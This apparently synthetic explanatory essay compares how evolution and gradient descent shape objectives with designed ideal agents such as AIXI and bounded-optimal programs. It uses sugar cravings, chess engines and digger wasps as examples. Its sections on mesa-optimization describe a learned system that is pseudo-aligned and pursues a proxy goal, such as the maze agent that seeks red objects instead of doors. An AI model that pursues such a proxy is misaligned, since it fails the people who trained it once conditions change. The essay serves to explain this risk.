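# How evolved and trained systems pursue objectives, compared with designed ideal agents, and why efficiency matters

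## How evolution, training and design relate a system to an objective

Animals and trained neural networks both do things that look purposeful. A bird builds a nest that holds its eggs, and a network trained to play chess picks moves that win games. Nobody wrote these purposes into the bird or the network. Natural selection shaped the bird's ancestors over many generations, a training procedure repeatedly adjusted the network's numbers, and both processes kept what produced good results. In contrast, an engineer who writes a chess program in the older style chooses checkmate as the goal, writes a rule for scoring positions by that goal, and adds a procedure that searches possible moves for those that lead to high scores. Anyone who reads her code can find the lines that specify the goal. The limiting case of her method is the ideal agent of decision theory, which has explicit beliefs and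 one utility function (a numerical ranking of outcomes) and always takes the action with the highest expected utility.

It matters in practice whether an evolved or trained system works internally like a designed ideal agent, because two systems that behave alike in familiar conditions can behave differently in unfamiliar ones.

### Two processes that score behaviour

Natural selection needs only a few conditions, which Boudry and Friederich's *The Selfish Machine?* takes from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, the variants survive and reproduce at different rates, and offspring inherit the traits that caused the difference. *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* (Tooby and Cosmides, 2015) describes how this process produces working designs. Reproduction copies an organism's genes into its offspring, with occasional errors. Most errors damage a design that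 already worked, and the damaged designs die out. A few improve it, and those leave more copies in each generation until they replace the older design. Tooby and Cosmides give the example of a mutation that makes people find family members sexually repugnant. Its carriers conceive fewer children with relatives, so fewer of their children have genetic diseases and more of them grow up to reproduce. Over generations the aversion becomes universal, and it works even in people who know nothing about genes.

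The score in this process is inclusive fitness, which counts an individual's own reproduction together with its effect on the reproduction of relatives, since relatives carry some of the same genes. Selection acts on links between situations and responses. Tooby and Cosmides point out that running is neither good nor bad in itself. It helps an animal survive when the animal runs away from a lion, but not when it runs toward one. Neural circuitry that connects the sight of a lion with flight therefore spreads. How the circuitry makes that connection affects the score only through the resources needed to build and run it.

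Gradient descent, the standard way to train a neural network, also works from a score. A network is a large set of adjustable numbers, its weights, which determine how it turns an input into an output. The loss is a number that measures how bad those outputs are. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, write the simplest version as

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = -\alpha \frac{\partial U(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

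where $x_i$ is one weight, $U$ is the loss, $t$ measures the progress of training and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets the size of the steps. In words: for each weight, the procedure works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight in the direction that lowers it. To take invented numbers, suppose the loss rises at a rate of 3 per unit of one weight and falls at a rate of 1 per unit of another. A step at learning rate 0.01 then lowers the first weight by 0.03 and raises the second by 0.01, after which the procedure measures again. The loss formula stays in the training code. All that reaches the network is the nudges.

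*You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that most modern techniques for aligning AI systems (making them do what their developers intend) work by changing the distribution of the training data. These techniques therefore shape the model's internal structure, and its behaviour on new inputs, only indirectly.

### Three kinds of objective

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) introduced a vocabulary for this situation that now appears in textbooks such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026). The *base objective* is the score that the selection process uses to choose among candidate systems. For evolution, it is approximately inclusive fitness. For a network, it is the training loss, or the expected reward if the network learns by trial and error.

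They define an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. When training produces a network that does this, they call the network a *mesa-optimizer* and the criterion its search uses the *mesa-objective* (*mesa* is meant as the opposite of *meta*, below instead of above). Many systems have no mesa-objective. For example, training selects an image classifier for low error, but the finished classifier generally does no search of its own.

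A system's *behavioural objective* is the objective an observer would infer from what the system does. Hubinger and colleagues describe it as the reward function that a perfect version of inverse reinforcement learning would return. Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of techniques that infer from behaviour a reward function that would explain it.

Behavioural objectives are easy to find, even for a bottle cap. A cap keeps water in a bottle because a person searched through possible designs for one that would, but the cap itself runs no search. Still, it perfectly maximises an objective that equals 1 if the cap does what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. A brick maximises an objective defined the same way. Such an objective rules nothing out, because one has to know what the object will do before one can fill in the formula. A behavioural objective is informative when it is shorter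 than a list of the behaviour and also correctly predicts behaviour in new cases.

Good performance in training can be consistent with more than one objective. In a toy example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, and it earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door. An agent that sought out red things would have earned the same reward. We therefore cannot tell which objective the agent has from its behavior in those mazes or, more seriously, from its training score. If the agent is then put in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, and it makes its way efficiently to the red objects, it has kept its skill at mazes but applied it to the wrong objective. Hubinger and colleagues call a system *pseudo-aligned* when its mesa-objective agrees with the base objective on past training data but not reliably beyond it. A system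 that does no internal search can have the same problem. *Deep Learning for Physicists* describes a classifier for cats and dogs in which the rule "white means dog" worked on the training data.

### The taste for sugar

The human appetite for sugar is a real example. *The Human Sweet Tooth* notes that sugar has calories and that sweet things in nature are rarely poisonous, so an animal that could detect sweetness and liked it had a quick guide to nourishing, safe food. Most mammals like sweetness from birth, according to the twin study *Genetic and Environmental Influences on Sweet Taste Liking and Related Traits*, and human newborns suck and make contented faces in response to sweet tastes. *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers* (Read the Sequences) describes the taste bud as a molecular sensor connected to reinforcement circuitry. The sensor responds and the animal comes to want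 more food like what it has just eaten, but nothing in this loop represents its descendants.

In other species too, the ability to taste sugar closely follows the ancestral diet. Cats have an otherwise working sense of taste but do not prefer sugar, and *Pseudogenization of a Sweet-Receptor Gene Accounts for Cats' Indifference toward Sugar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2005) traced this to a receptor gene that no longer functions. *Functional Analyses of Bitter Taste Receptors in Domestic Cats (Felis catus)* reports that several other strict meat-eaters lost the gene independently. This is presumably because they had no need to detect plant sugars. All birds appear to have lost the gene too, and hummingbirds, which live largely on nectar, now detect sugar with a receptor that originally detected amino acids.

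Colonial trade and industry then changed the human environment by spreading sugar from large cane fields around the world. *Sweet Taste Is Complex* reports that sugar consumption rose from 5 kilograms per person per year in 1800 to 70 kilograms later. The appetite for sugar did not shrink to match. In the United Kingdom, according to the twin study, only 9% of children and 19% of adults met the recommendation on free sugars. According to *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, mechanisms that once prompted people to eat rare high-calorie food immediately now misfire by running continuously, which leads to obesity and diabetes.

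Calorie-free sweeteners are a clearer example than cake. *Disrupting the Gut–Brain Axis* explains that sweetness reliably predicted calories in ancestral environments, and that these compounds break the link. Sweetness can also fail as a signal of safety. Ethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze, is sweet and poisonous, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* attributes a large proportion of accidental poisoning deaths among dogs to it.

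Learning, emotion and the body's metabolic state all influence the attraction to sugar, so it is not a fixed reflex. *Is eating behavior manipulated by the gastrointestinal microbiota?* argues that a mismatch with ancestral scarcity is not enough to explain unhealthy eating. The example is meant to show only that people go on liking sweetness when the calories harm them, and when there are no calories at all, not to explain obesity.

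### Executing adaptations

Tooby and Cosmides generalise the case, calling organisms "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers". An adaptation is an inherited mechanism that selection built because it solved some recurring problem. Rival mechanisms were sorted by fitness in the past, but the mechanisms themselves drive the animal's behaviour today. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) therefore conclude in *The Past Explains the Present* that behaviour is still adaptive only to the extent that present conditions happen to resemble past ones. They attribute the view that organisms pursue fitness to a confusion of levels. Evolution and goal-seeking inside an animal both involve feedback, and the resemblance tempts people to credit the animal with evolution's "goal". Animals do have goals, since some psychological mechanisms represent a desired state and regulate behaviour until it comes about. In the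 vocabulary above, people have mesa-objectives, but inclusive fitness is not normally one of them.

Some of their evidence concerns reproduction. Many men pay for sex with prostitutes who they hope are using contraception, yet sperm banks have to pay men to donate, although a donation may well lead to offspring. And in wealthy nations, people who could afford more children choose to have fewer. The evidence from family size is weaker. Many evolutionary demographers have argued that low fertility may be adaptive in modern economies because parents can invest more in each child, as *The offspring quantity–quality trade-off and human fertility variation* reports. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* lists hypotheses about parental investment alongside adaptive lag, the hypothesis that contraception has separated sex from reproduction and that selection never shaped a psychology for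 choosing the best family size. According to *The Reproductive Ecology of Industrial Societies, Part I*, behavioural ecologists assumed that people in industrial societies were unlikely to be maximising fitness, which may partly explain why they long neglected to study them. Sperm donation is harder to explain as adaptive. An anonymous donor does not help raise the child, so he faces no trade-off between number and quality.

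Some critics reply that the slogan confuses why a system acts with how it acts. They point out that a chess program only executes instructions, yet it is still playing to win. It chooses its moves by executing instructions, and it chooses those particular moves because they maximise its prospects. In the same way, they say, organisms maximise their *expected* fitness by executing adaptations. On this view, a person who eats too much sugar is still maximising expected fitness, but with out-of-date expectations, just as Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, was still a maximiser in the games it lost.

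As the objection says, every physical system executes something, so execution alone doesn't show whether a system has a goal. We can test for one by changing the circumstances and seeing whether the behaviour changes in ways that still serve the goal. Given a position that has never occurred in any game, the chess program works out a new move that tends toward checkmate. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Adaptation executors*, if taste buds were fitness maximisers, people on a diet with too many calories and too few micronutrients might begin to find lettuce delicious and cheeseburgers distasteful. Sugar has been cheap for two centuries, but tastes have not reversed in this way.

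Out-of-date expectations don't explain it either. A mistaken expectation should change when the organism gets the right information, but diet soda still tastes sweet to people who know it has no calories, and couples use contraception because they know it lowers their chances of conceiving. One could rescue the hypothesis by defining an organism's "expectations" as whatever beliefs would make its behaviour maximise fitness, but this definition, like the bottle cap's objective, would fit any behaviour and so couldn't help predict it.

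The same test shows that people do pursue sweetness flexibly. When it was scarce, they planted cane and shipped the product across oceans, and when calories became a problem, they turned to compounds that taste sweet without the calories. No ancestral rule covers either project, and both required planning to satisfy the taste. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction between plants, which only run heuristics that evolution selected in advance, and human brains, which also run their own searches for ways to meet their own objectives and so can do things that are entirely new from the standpoint of evolution.

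A designed program has a version of this limit too. If the chess authorities ruled that stalemate counts as a win, a chess program would keep avoiding stalemate in good positions until somebody edited its scoring rule, because it adapts its moves to the goal in its code, not to what its owner now wants. The engineer does have the advantage of knowing where to make that edit.

### How far evolution resembles gradient descent

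Arguments about AI often draw on the human case, but this is justified only to the extent that evolution and training are alike. Hubinger and colleagues are cautious about the comparison with evolution, describing it in a footnote as "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof.

Evolution and training do share two features. Both score what a system does without specifying how it does it, and both work by small changes to what already exists. Working by small changes limits what they can find. Tooby and Cosmides observe that humans and their ancestors lived for millions of years among forests of cellulose, which is made of sugar, and that the ability to digest it would have prevented all starvation. The necessary enzymes never evolved. But the ability to digest milk in adulthood, which required only a small change to a system every infant has, spread quickly in populations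 that kept livestock.

Whitelam and colleagues give the resemblance a mathematical form. Their procedure adds a small random number to every weight of a network, with a typical size $\sigma$, and then decides whether to keep the change. It always keeps a change that lowers the loss. It keeps a change that raises the loss by $\Delta U$ with probability $e^{-\beta \Delta U}$, where a larger $\beta$ means stricter rejection. Any mutation is exactly as likely as its opposite, and for small mutations, if one of the pair lowers the loss, the other raises it by about the same amount. The procedure rejects the harmful one slightly more often, so the weights drift downhill on average even though no single mutation aimed there. The average drift is

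$$\frac{d\langle x_i \rangle}{dt} = -\frac{\beta\sigma^2}{2} \frac{\partial U(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of $\beta\sigma^2/2$. An individual run follows the same course with random noise added. The correspondence is exact only as the mutations become vanishingly small, though simulations with finite mutations also showed it, in shallow and in deep networks.

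This bears on a contrast that the cognitive scientist Mani Hamidi draws in a talk written up as Sensorimotor AI's *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of RL under Evolutionary Light (Mani Hamidi)*. In "instructional" learning, such as gradient descent, an error signal directs each change, whereas in "selectionist" learning, such as evolution, variants arise without direction and a filter then acts on them. The proof shows that this distinction can disappear on average, at least in a simple setting with one network and one loss. Hamidi, however, emphasizes populations that spread into separate niches, where grass and grasshoppers need not compete and no common score ranks them. Whitelam and colleagues also say that more complicated evolutionary schemes do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

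The resemblance fails most clearly in how changes enter the system. In the proof, mutations act directly on the weights, whereas biological mutations act on genes, and a genome does not specify a brain's connections one by one. *On the Parallels Between Evolutionary Theory and the State of AI* (2025) stresses that the genome is not a blueprint of the organism, since some structures and responses form only in response to the environment and the rest of the body. A mutation alters the process of growth and may change many connections at once, while gradient descent calculates a separate correction for every weight. The paper also identifies a difference in the supply of variation: training starts from random weights and strengthens the useful patterns among them, but it has no mechanism for adding new variation to a finished structure, and a gradient in a new direction can disrupt what the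 network has already learned.

Boudry and Friederich add further differences, which concern the AI industry as a whole rather than the training of one network. Engineers foresee some of the effects of a change, replace whole designs at once, and copy ideas across lineages, each of which makes the process less Darwinian.

The point at which an objective enters a system affects how long a mismatch lasts. Tooby and Cosmides estimate that complex adaptations take hundreds of generations to build, so two centuries of cheap sugar are too short for evolution to have redesigned the appetite. Gradient descent can start to correct the maze agent as soon as its training includes red objects that are not doors. But it cannot correct a difference that never affects the score, and the human sweet tooth was in the same position before the sugar trade. *Deep Learning for Physicists* states the general principle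 that the internal objective and the training objective have to agree only on the training data.

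## Ideal agents, and the best a system with limited computation can do

An ideal agent picks its action by a single calculation. For each action open to it, it lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the value it puts on each outcome by the probability of that outcome if it takes the action, and adds up the products. The total is the action's expected utility, and the agent takes the action with the highest total. Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, give the formula, which for a list of separate outcomes reads

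$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_o p(o \mid a)\, u(o)$$

where $p(o \mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ after action $a$, $u(o)$ is the utility of that outcome, and "arg max" means the action for which the sum is largest.

Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 10 to a dry walk without an umbrella, 2 to a wet one, and 8 to any walk with an umbrella. If it thinks the chance of rain is 30%, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 2 = 7.6, which is less than 8, so it takes the umbrella. At a 20% chance of rain, the expected utility rises to 8.4, and it leaves the umbrella behind. Its choice changed because its beliefs changed, while its utilities stayed the same. An ideal agent can still get wet, because it chooses based on its beliefs about the chance of rain.

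The formula doesn't specify where the probabilities come from or how long the calculation takes. The definition of AIXI, the most extreme ideal agent in the literature, fully specifies where the probabilities come from but places no limit on computation time.

### An agent that considers every computable world

Marcus Hutter introduced the model in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). He combined decision theory with Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which predicts a sequence by weighing all the computer programs that could have produced it. AIXI lives in cycles: in cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$ and receives an observation $o_k$ and a numerical reward $r_k$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the simplest version on one line:

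$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The equation is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the world, and $U$ is a universal computer that runs it. The last sum covers every program that outputs exactly the observations and rewards in question when fed the agent's actions. A program of length $\ell(q)$ bits has weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, so a program ten bits longer than another has 1/1,024 of the weight. AIXI learns only by dropping programs from the sum when an observation contradicts them. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until cycle $m$, the end of the agent's life. The alternating maxima and sums represent planning. They find the action with the highest total reward, averaged over what the world may send back, assuming the agent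 also takes the best action at every later cycle.

The agent here maximizes reward, but it could be given a different goal. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) replaces the sum of rewards with other utility functions and works out when the result is still well defined.

Hutter called AIXI a "gold standard" for intelligent agents. Shane Legg and Hutter later defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that AIXI is the upper bound by that definition. But how simple an environment is depends on the programming language used to describe it. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some languages produce starting weights so bad that AIXI never comes to act optimally in its actual environment unless some added mechanism makes it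 explore more.

No computer can run AIXI, however fast it is. AIXI depends on the total weight of the programs whose output matches what the agent has seen, and a computer can only approach that total from below. It could start all the programs at once and add each one's weight when its output matches, but some programs run forever without printing anything more, and no general method can identify them. So there is no way to know how much weight the programs still running will add.

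Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *On the Computability of AIXI* that the standard version of AIXI, with an unlimited future, cannot be computed even by a procedure that gives a provisional answer at any moment and eventually settles on the right one. Hutter's 2012 survey had described the one-line version, which has a fixed lifetime, as computable in this sense. One difficulty is ties. If two actions look equally good so far, more computation may or may not ever separate them, and the provisional answer can switch back and forth forever. The usual definition of value also counts only futures in which the agent survives forever, which adds further questions that no finite computation can settle. Leike and Hutter do recover a procedure that eventually settles by changing that definition and accepting any action whose value is within a small margin $\varepsilon$ of the best, but nobody can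 tell when its answer has become good enough to use.

AIXItl, a variant of AIXI with limits on program length and running time, is computable but still intractable. MC-AIXI-CTW, the best working approximation in Hutter's survey, replaced the sum over all programs with a data-compression method and sampled possible futures instead of computing the full plan. It learned TicTacToe, Pacman and a miniature form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules. *From AGI to ASI* warns that the computation needed by brute-force versions would grow very rapidly with each equal step in measured intelligence.

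### How a chess program falls short

In chess, the rules are known, chance plays no part and every game ends. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, pointed out that a machine could therefore play perfectly in principle by following every line of play to its end, marking each end as a win, a draw or a loss, and working backward to the present position. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives $10^{120}$. Shannon wrote that at one line per microsecond, the first move would take over $10^{90}$ years, though dividing his figures gives about $10^{106}$. A dictionary with the right move for every position would need about $10^{43}$ entries.

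Shannon proposed searching a few moves deep and then estimating who is ahead. His sample scoring rule adds up each side's points and subtracts Black's total from White's. A king is worth 200 points, a queen 9, a rook 5, a bishop or a knight 3, and a pawn 1. A side loses half a point for each pawn weakness of certain kinds, such as a pawn with no neighbours to defend it, and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move it has.

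Shannon gave the king a value so large that losing the king outweighs everything else. Only this value concerns the object of the game. The other values are generalisations from past games, and he thought every one of them probably had counterexamples.

The program assumes that its opponent will choose the reply that is worst for the program. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves, Black has three replies to each, and the scoring rule rates the nine resulting positions. After Black's best replies, White's three moves score +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. Like the ideal agent, the program predicts the outcome of each option, assigns it a value and chooses the highest, but it stops the calculation early and uses an estimate instead of the true value. Either shortcut can make it lose the game. If the search stops just after White has captured a queen and just before Black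 takes White's queen in return, the rule rates White's position nine points too high.

Shannon also considered a program that would follow only the promising lines, but follow them further. According to Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon*, he and other early programmers preferred this design, and it was the more popular one until the 1970s. By then, faster computers and more efficient methods of exhaustive search had made programs that examined every line to a fixed depth stronger. Which design was better therefore depended partly on the computer running it.

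### From the best action to the best program

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) includes the machine in its definition of rationality. Earlier definitions left it out. One required only that a program *eventually* return what would have been the right action when it started thinking, but a chess program that meets this requirement may take $10^{50}$ times too long. The statistician I. J. Good suggested in 1971 that an agent should maximise expected utility after taking into account the time and computation that deliberation uses. The agent would then find the best stretch of thinking to do for each decision. But finding it also takes thinking, and Russell and Subramanian observe that this is often harder than the original decision problem.

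They conclude that we should stop grading actions, or episodes of thought, and grade whole programs. In their notation a perfectly rational agent has the behaviour

$$f_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_f V(f, \mathbf{E})$$

where $\mathbf{E}$ is the set of environments the agent may face, $V$ is the average utility it obtains there, and $f$ ranges over every conceivable way of turning observations into actions. A *bounded-optimal* agent runs the program

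$$l_{\text{opt}} = \arg\max_{l \in \mathcal{L}_M} V(l, M, \mathbf{E})$$

where $M$ is a particular machine and $\mathcal{L}_M$ is the set of programs that it can run. The first maximum usually picks out behaviour that no program on the machine can produce. Under tournament rules, a program that searched every line of chess to the end would lose on time before making its first move. The second maximum is always within reach of the machine. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold only finitely many programs (2 to the power of about 67 million), and at least one of these must have the best expected score against a given set of grandmasters. Russell and Subramanian cheerfully admit that they cannot say which.

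The utility function in these definitions is part of the designer's problem. Russell and Subramanian say explicitly that a program may represent it but doesn't have to. The utility function therefore corresponds to the base objective, and a program can perform as well as possible on that objective without having a mesa-objective.

Their example is a mail-sorting machine that scans the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to the right bin before the next one arrives, at an unpredictable time. It can use different recognition procedures, and slower ones are more accurate. When the next letter arrives, the machine acts on the best answer it has, or puts the current letter in a reject bin if it has none.

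The best program depends on the kind of time pressure. If the deadline is known, the machine should run the most accurate procedure that finishes in time. If each second has a fixed price $c$, it should run the procedure with the highest value of $q - ct$, where $q$ is the expected quality of its answer and $t$ its running time. With an unpredictable deadline, it may pay to run several procedures in turn, the quick ones first. Russell and Subramanian give a small case with three procedures, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7, and a deadline equally likely to fall at any point in the next 10 seconds. The most accurate procedure alone is worth only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, because it finishes in time in just 30% of cases. The 2-second procedure followed by the 5-second one is worth 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. (The 5-second procedure alone does equally well here,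 so in this case the sequence has no advantage over the best single choice.)

In the simulation, which had 40 procedures to choose from, the best sequence beat the best single procedure by about 7% on the same hardware at about six letters a minute, the rate at which both designs performed best. Its lead grew as the arrival times became more variable. This optimal sorter works through a fixed list and uses the latest answer, without comparing the expected utilities of the bins while it runs. The algorithm that ordered the list did the optimisation beforehand.

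A drawback of the strict definition is that a slightly faster machine may have a different best program. Russell and Subramanian therefore also define a looser standard. A program meets it if, in sufficiently complex environments, its worst-case performance on a machine faster by some constant factor is at least as good as that of any other program on the original machine. For the mail sorter, they built a single program that, on a machine four times as fast, outperformed the specially optimised sequences at every arrival rate they tried.

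### Subtracting the cost of thinking

Psychologists and economists reached similar ideas by studying people. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that a sensible way of deciding has to suit both the environment and the decision-maker's mental limits. He proposed that people often *satisfice*, taking the first option that is good enough. Lieder and Griffiths give the example of someone choosing among seven gambles who wants to win at least $5. If every payoff of the second gamble lies between $5.50 and $9.75, she may take it without looking at the other five. Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues later catalogued many such fast heuristics, which use a little of the available information and far less computation than calculating expected utilities would require. In their view, these heuristics succeed because they exploit regularities in natural environments. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had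 earlier emphasised the systematic errors that heuristics produce.

Lieder and Griffiths take bounded optimality from computer science and use it to work out when a heuristic is the right one to have. In slightly simplified form, their *resource-rational* heuristic is

$$h^* = \arg\max_{h \in H_B} \Big( \mathbb{E}[u(\text{result})] - \mathbb{E}[\text{cost}(t_h, \rho, \lambda)] \Big)$$

where $H_B$ is the set of heuristics that a given brain can carry out, $t_h$ is the time the heuristic takes, $\rho$ is the amount of mental resources it ties up, and $\lambda$ is the value of those resources per unit of time. The cost is an opportunity cost, since effort spent on this decision is not available for the next. Lieder and Griffiths do not think that people solve this equation in their heads, which would be one more expensive calculation. They propose that evolution, childhood development and learning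 have mostly solved it in advance, and that the solution is often a simple rule.

An invented example shows how the subtraction works. A planner considers every option and always finds the best one, which is worth 10 points. Subtracting 2 points for its computation leaves 8. A stored rule earns 9 points when it works and nothing when it fails, and only 0.1 points are subtracted for applying it. If the rule works in 95% of cases, it averages 0.95 × 9 − 0.1 = 8.45 points and beats the planner. If it works in only 60% of cases, it averages 0.6 × 9 − 0.1 = 5.3 points and the planner wins. The two score the same when the rule works in 90% of cases.

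Which program is better depends on how much computation subtracts from the score and on the environment. If thinking subtracted 1.5 instead of 2, the planner would net 8.5 and overtake even the reliable rule. Suppose instead that selection installed the rule in an environment where it worked 95% of the time, and the system then moved to one where it works 60% of the time. The rule was the right choice in the first environment but is a bad one in the second, and it contains nothing that would detect the change.

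The formula is informative only if independent evidence supports how heavily it penalizes computation. A researcher who could set the penalties freely after seeing the behaviour could make almost any habit come out as optimal, much as one can write an objective for a bottle cap. Lieder and Griffiths tell researchers to revise their assumptions about the mind when predictions fail, but only within reason, and they accept that an analysis may still find people well short of the optimum.

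### Whether selection finds the optimum

A best program for a machine must exist, but evolution and training are not guaranteed to produce it. There are 2 to the power of 67 million candidates, and the best one could be out of reach of any process that moves by small improvements. For example, human ancestors never evolved enzymes that digest cellulose.

The proponents largely concede this. Russell and Subramanian expect strict bounded optimality to be hard to achieve for anything much more complicated than their sorter. They prove that a sorter that learns its procedures can come close, falling short by at most $\varepsilon + 2\varepsilon_q$ with high probability, where $\varepsilon$ is how far each learned procedure falls below the best one with the same running time, and $\varepsilon_q$ is the error in estimating how good the procedures are. But the proof assumes that the learning method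 reliably gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best and that the letters keep coming from the same distribution. The objection is that evolution and gradient descent may not be such methods, and how far a local process can get depends on the kind of program it has to reach. Lieder and Griffiths say we shouldn't expect people's heuristics to be perfectly resource-rational, because the mechanisms of adaptation are themselves limited.

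Selection favours using less computation only if the amount used affects the score. In animals it does, because brain tissue uses energy and slow decisions can be fatal. An ordinary network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic on every input, and the standard loss does not penalise it. The network is therefore more like the mail sorter with a known deadline than the one penalised for every second it takes, because leaving capacity unused does not lower its loss, but it cannot exceed its limit.

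Bounded optimality is a standard for evolved and trained systems, and we need experiments to tell whether a given system meets it. Lieder and Griffiths describe one such measurement. In some laboratory tasks, people watch a cloud of moving dots and repeatedly judge, for points, whether more of them are going left or right. Waiting makes each answer more accurate but leaves time for fewer answers, and one can calculate the stopping point that earns the most points per second. Researchers found that people waited longer than this optimum, contrary to their long-held suspicion that people decide too hastily. Some of the errors were unavoidable, because no observer with noisy vision and limited time could answer perfectly, but people could have avoided the points they lost by waiting too long.

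The planner and the rule show the same two kinds of loss. An ideal agent, for which thinking uses no resources, would earn 10. The machine can earn at most 8.45, using the reliable rule, and further selection between its two programs cannot recover the missing 1.55. If selection had settled on the planner instead, the system would net 8, and the extra loss of 0.45 would be a failure of selection. Yet the planner would look more like the ideal agent, and it would never make a visible mistake. Someone who saw the two systems only in the 5% of cases where the rule fails would wrongly conclude that the planner was the better program.

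## Systems with a separable goal and systems without one

The planner and the stored rule also differ in how someone would redirect them to a new goal. The planner ranks options by a score, so someone could change only the score and keep the rest of the program. The rule links situations to actions and contains no separate goal, so redirecting it means writing a different rule.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *“Clean” vs. “messy” goal-directedness*, distinguishes two kinds of system. A system with *clean* goal-directedness has a "goal slot" that specifies what it pursues and a "goal-pursuing engine" made up of a model of the world, an ability to work out means to ends, and other skills. Training that changed only the contents of the slot would make the same engine pursue a different goal. In a system with *messy* goal-directedness, the pursuit of a goal comes from a tangle of heuristics,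 impulses and desires that respond to local circumstances, and the goals are hard to separate from the beliefs or skills.

Carlsmith illustrates how values and skills can mix with two equally intelligent and fit applicants for a job on a factory farm. Bob loves animals and wants to give his wages to animal charities. Fred cares about neither animals nor money, but he loves doing the farm's tasks efficiently. If Bob's goals were separate from his skills, he could use his skills to do the job as well as Fred. Carlsmith expects Fred to do better, because Bob would handle the animals less roughly and horror would distract him. Carlsmith concedes that many people, such as spies in governments they despise, work well for reasons unrelated to the work. The example therefore doesn't show how much values and skills mix in most people.

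Carlsmith says he is not fully clear on the distinction himself. One danger is confusing levels of description, since all computation consists of small local steps that don't look goal-directed by themselves. In Shannon's chess program, the line that adds nine points for a queen is one such step. We call the program clean because it has a larger part, the scoring rule, that a programmer can replace without changing the search. Similarly, a network that looks tangled at the level of individual neurons might have a separable goal at a coarser level.

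Even Shannon's program does not fully separate its goal from its beliefs, because the points it assigns to queens and pawns encode beliefs about how to win. If the rules changed so that the first player to lose every piece won, the programmer would have to revise those points as well as the goal.

### What the digger wasp does

Carlsmith also relates messiness to brittleness, using the word "sphexish", after the digger wasp *Sphex*. A sphexish system seems to pursue a goal, but its rules stop serving that goal when circumstances change a little. In the anecdote behind the word, a female wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young and drags it to the entrance of her burrow. She leaves it there, goes inside as if to check the burrow, then comes out and pulls the cricket in. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the entrance and checks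 the burrow again. In the popular version, she never learns to pull it straight in, and one wasp went through the routine forty times.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote and found that the experiments had never supported it so neatly. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repeats in 1879, but he also found a colony of the same species whose wasps pulled the cricket straight in after a few repeats. Around 1900 George and Elizabeth Peckham tested an American wasp on several days, and she never repeated the routine more than seven times before dragging her prey inside. Wooldridge, the engineer whose 1963 book spread the anecdote, seems to have taken it from a book that gave the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who coined "sphexish", and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made his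 version famous.

In 1985 Jane Brockmann published a more systematic test of 31 wasps, moving each wasp's prey up to fifteen times. Twelve wasps repeated the routine every time, ten broke out of it, five gave up looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons. So a sizeable minority did what the anecdote describes, at least for fifteen rounds.

The wasps' persistence may be useful. Brockmann thought it was almost certainly an adaptive response to the risk of prey getting stuck in the burrow. Walter Teschner noted that some wasps turn around inside the burrow, so an inspection that looks superfluous puts them in position to pull the prey in. Neither explanation requires the wasp to represent the reason for her behavior.

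Digger wasps are flexible in other tasks. Gerard Baerends and his wife studied a species that supplies several nests at once, and used plaster nests to change the number of caterpillars inside. What a wasp found when she visited a nest affected how much food she brought for the rest of that day and the next. Someone who saw only this behaviour would think the wasp much less rigid than someone who saw only the cricket test would.

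We should therefore ask how brittle a given behaviour is under a given change, instead of classifying whole systems as brittle or flexible. Carlsmith likewise treats sphexishness as a spectrum. He suggests that AlphaStar, a program trained to play the strategy game StarCraft, adapts to some kinds of variety well enough to win games reliably but is still brittle in other respects.

He suspects people are somewhere in the middle. They can usually work out how to do an unfamiliar task from a description, and often do a decent job on the first try, which takes a general ability to reason from ends to means. But the same person may not want a cookie until she walks past the jar, and then grab one without having decided to. An experienced bond trader may rely on instincts that work better than explicit reasoning in the bond market but would work badly in cryptocurrency.

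### Search, feedback and answers computed in advance

A system with a separable goal can pick its actions in different ways. It may search at run time, generating options and evaluating them before it acts. It may instead respond continually to feedback, or apply a function that earlier optimisation produced.

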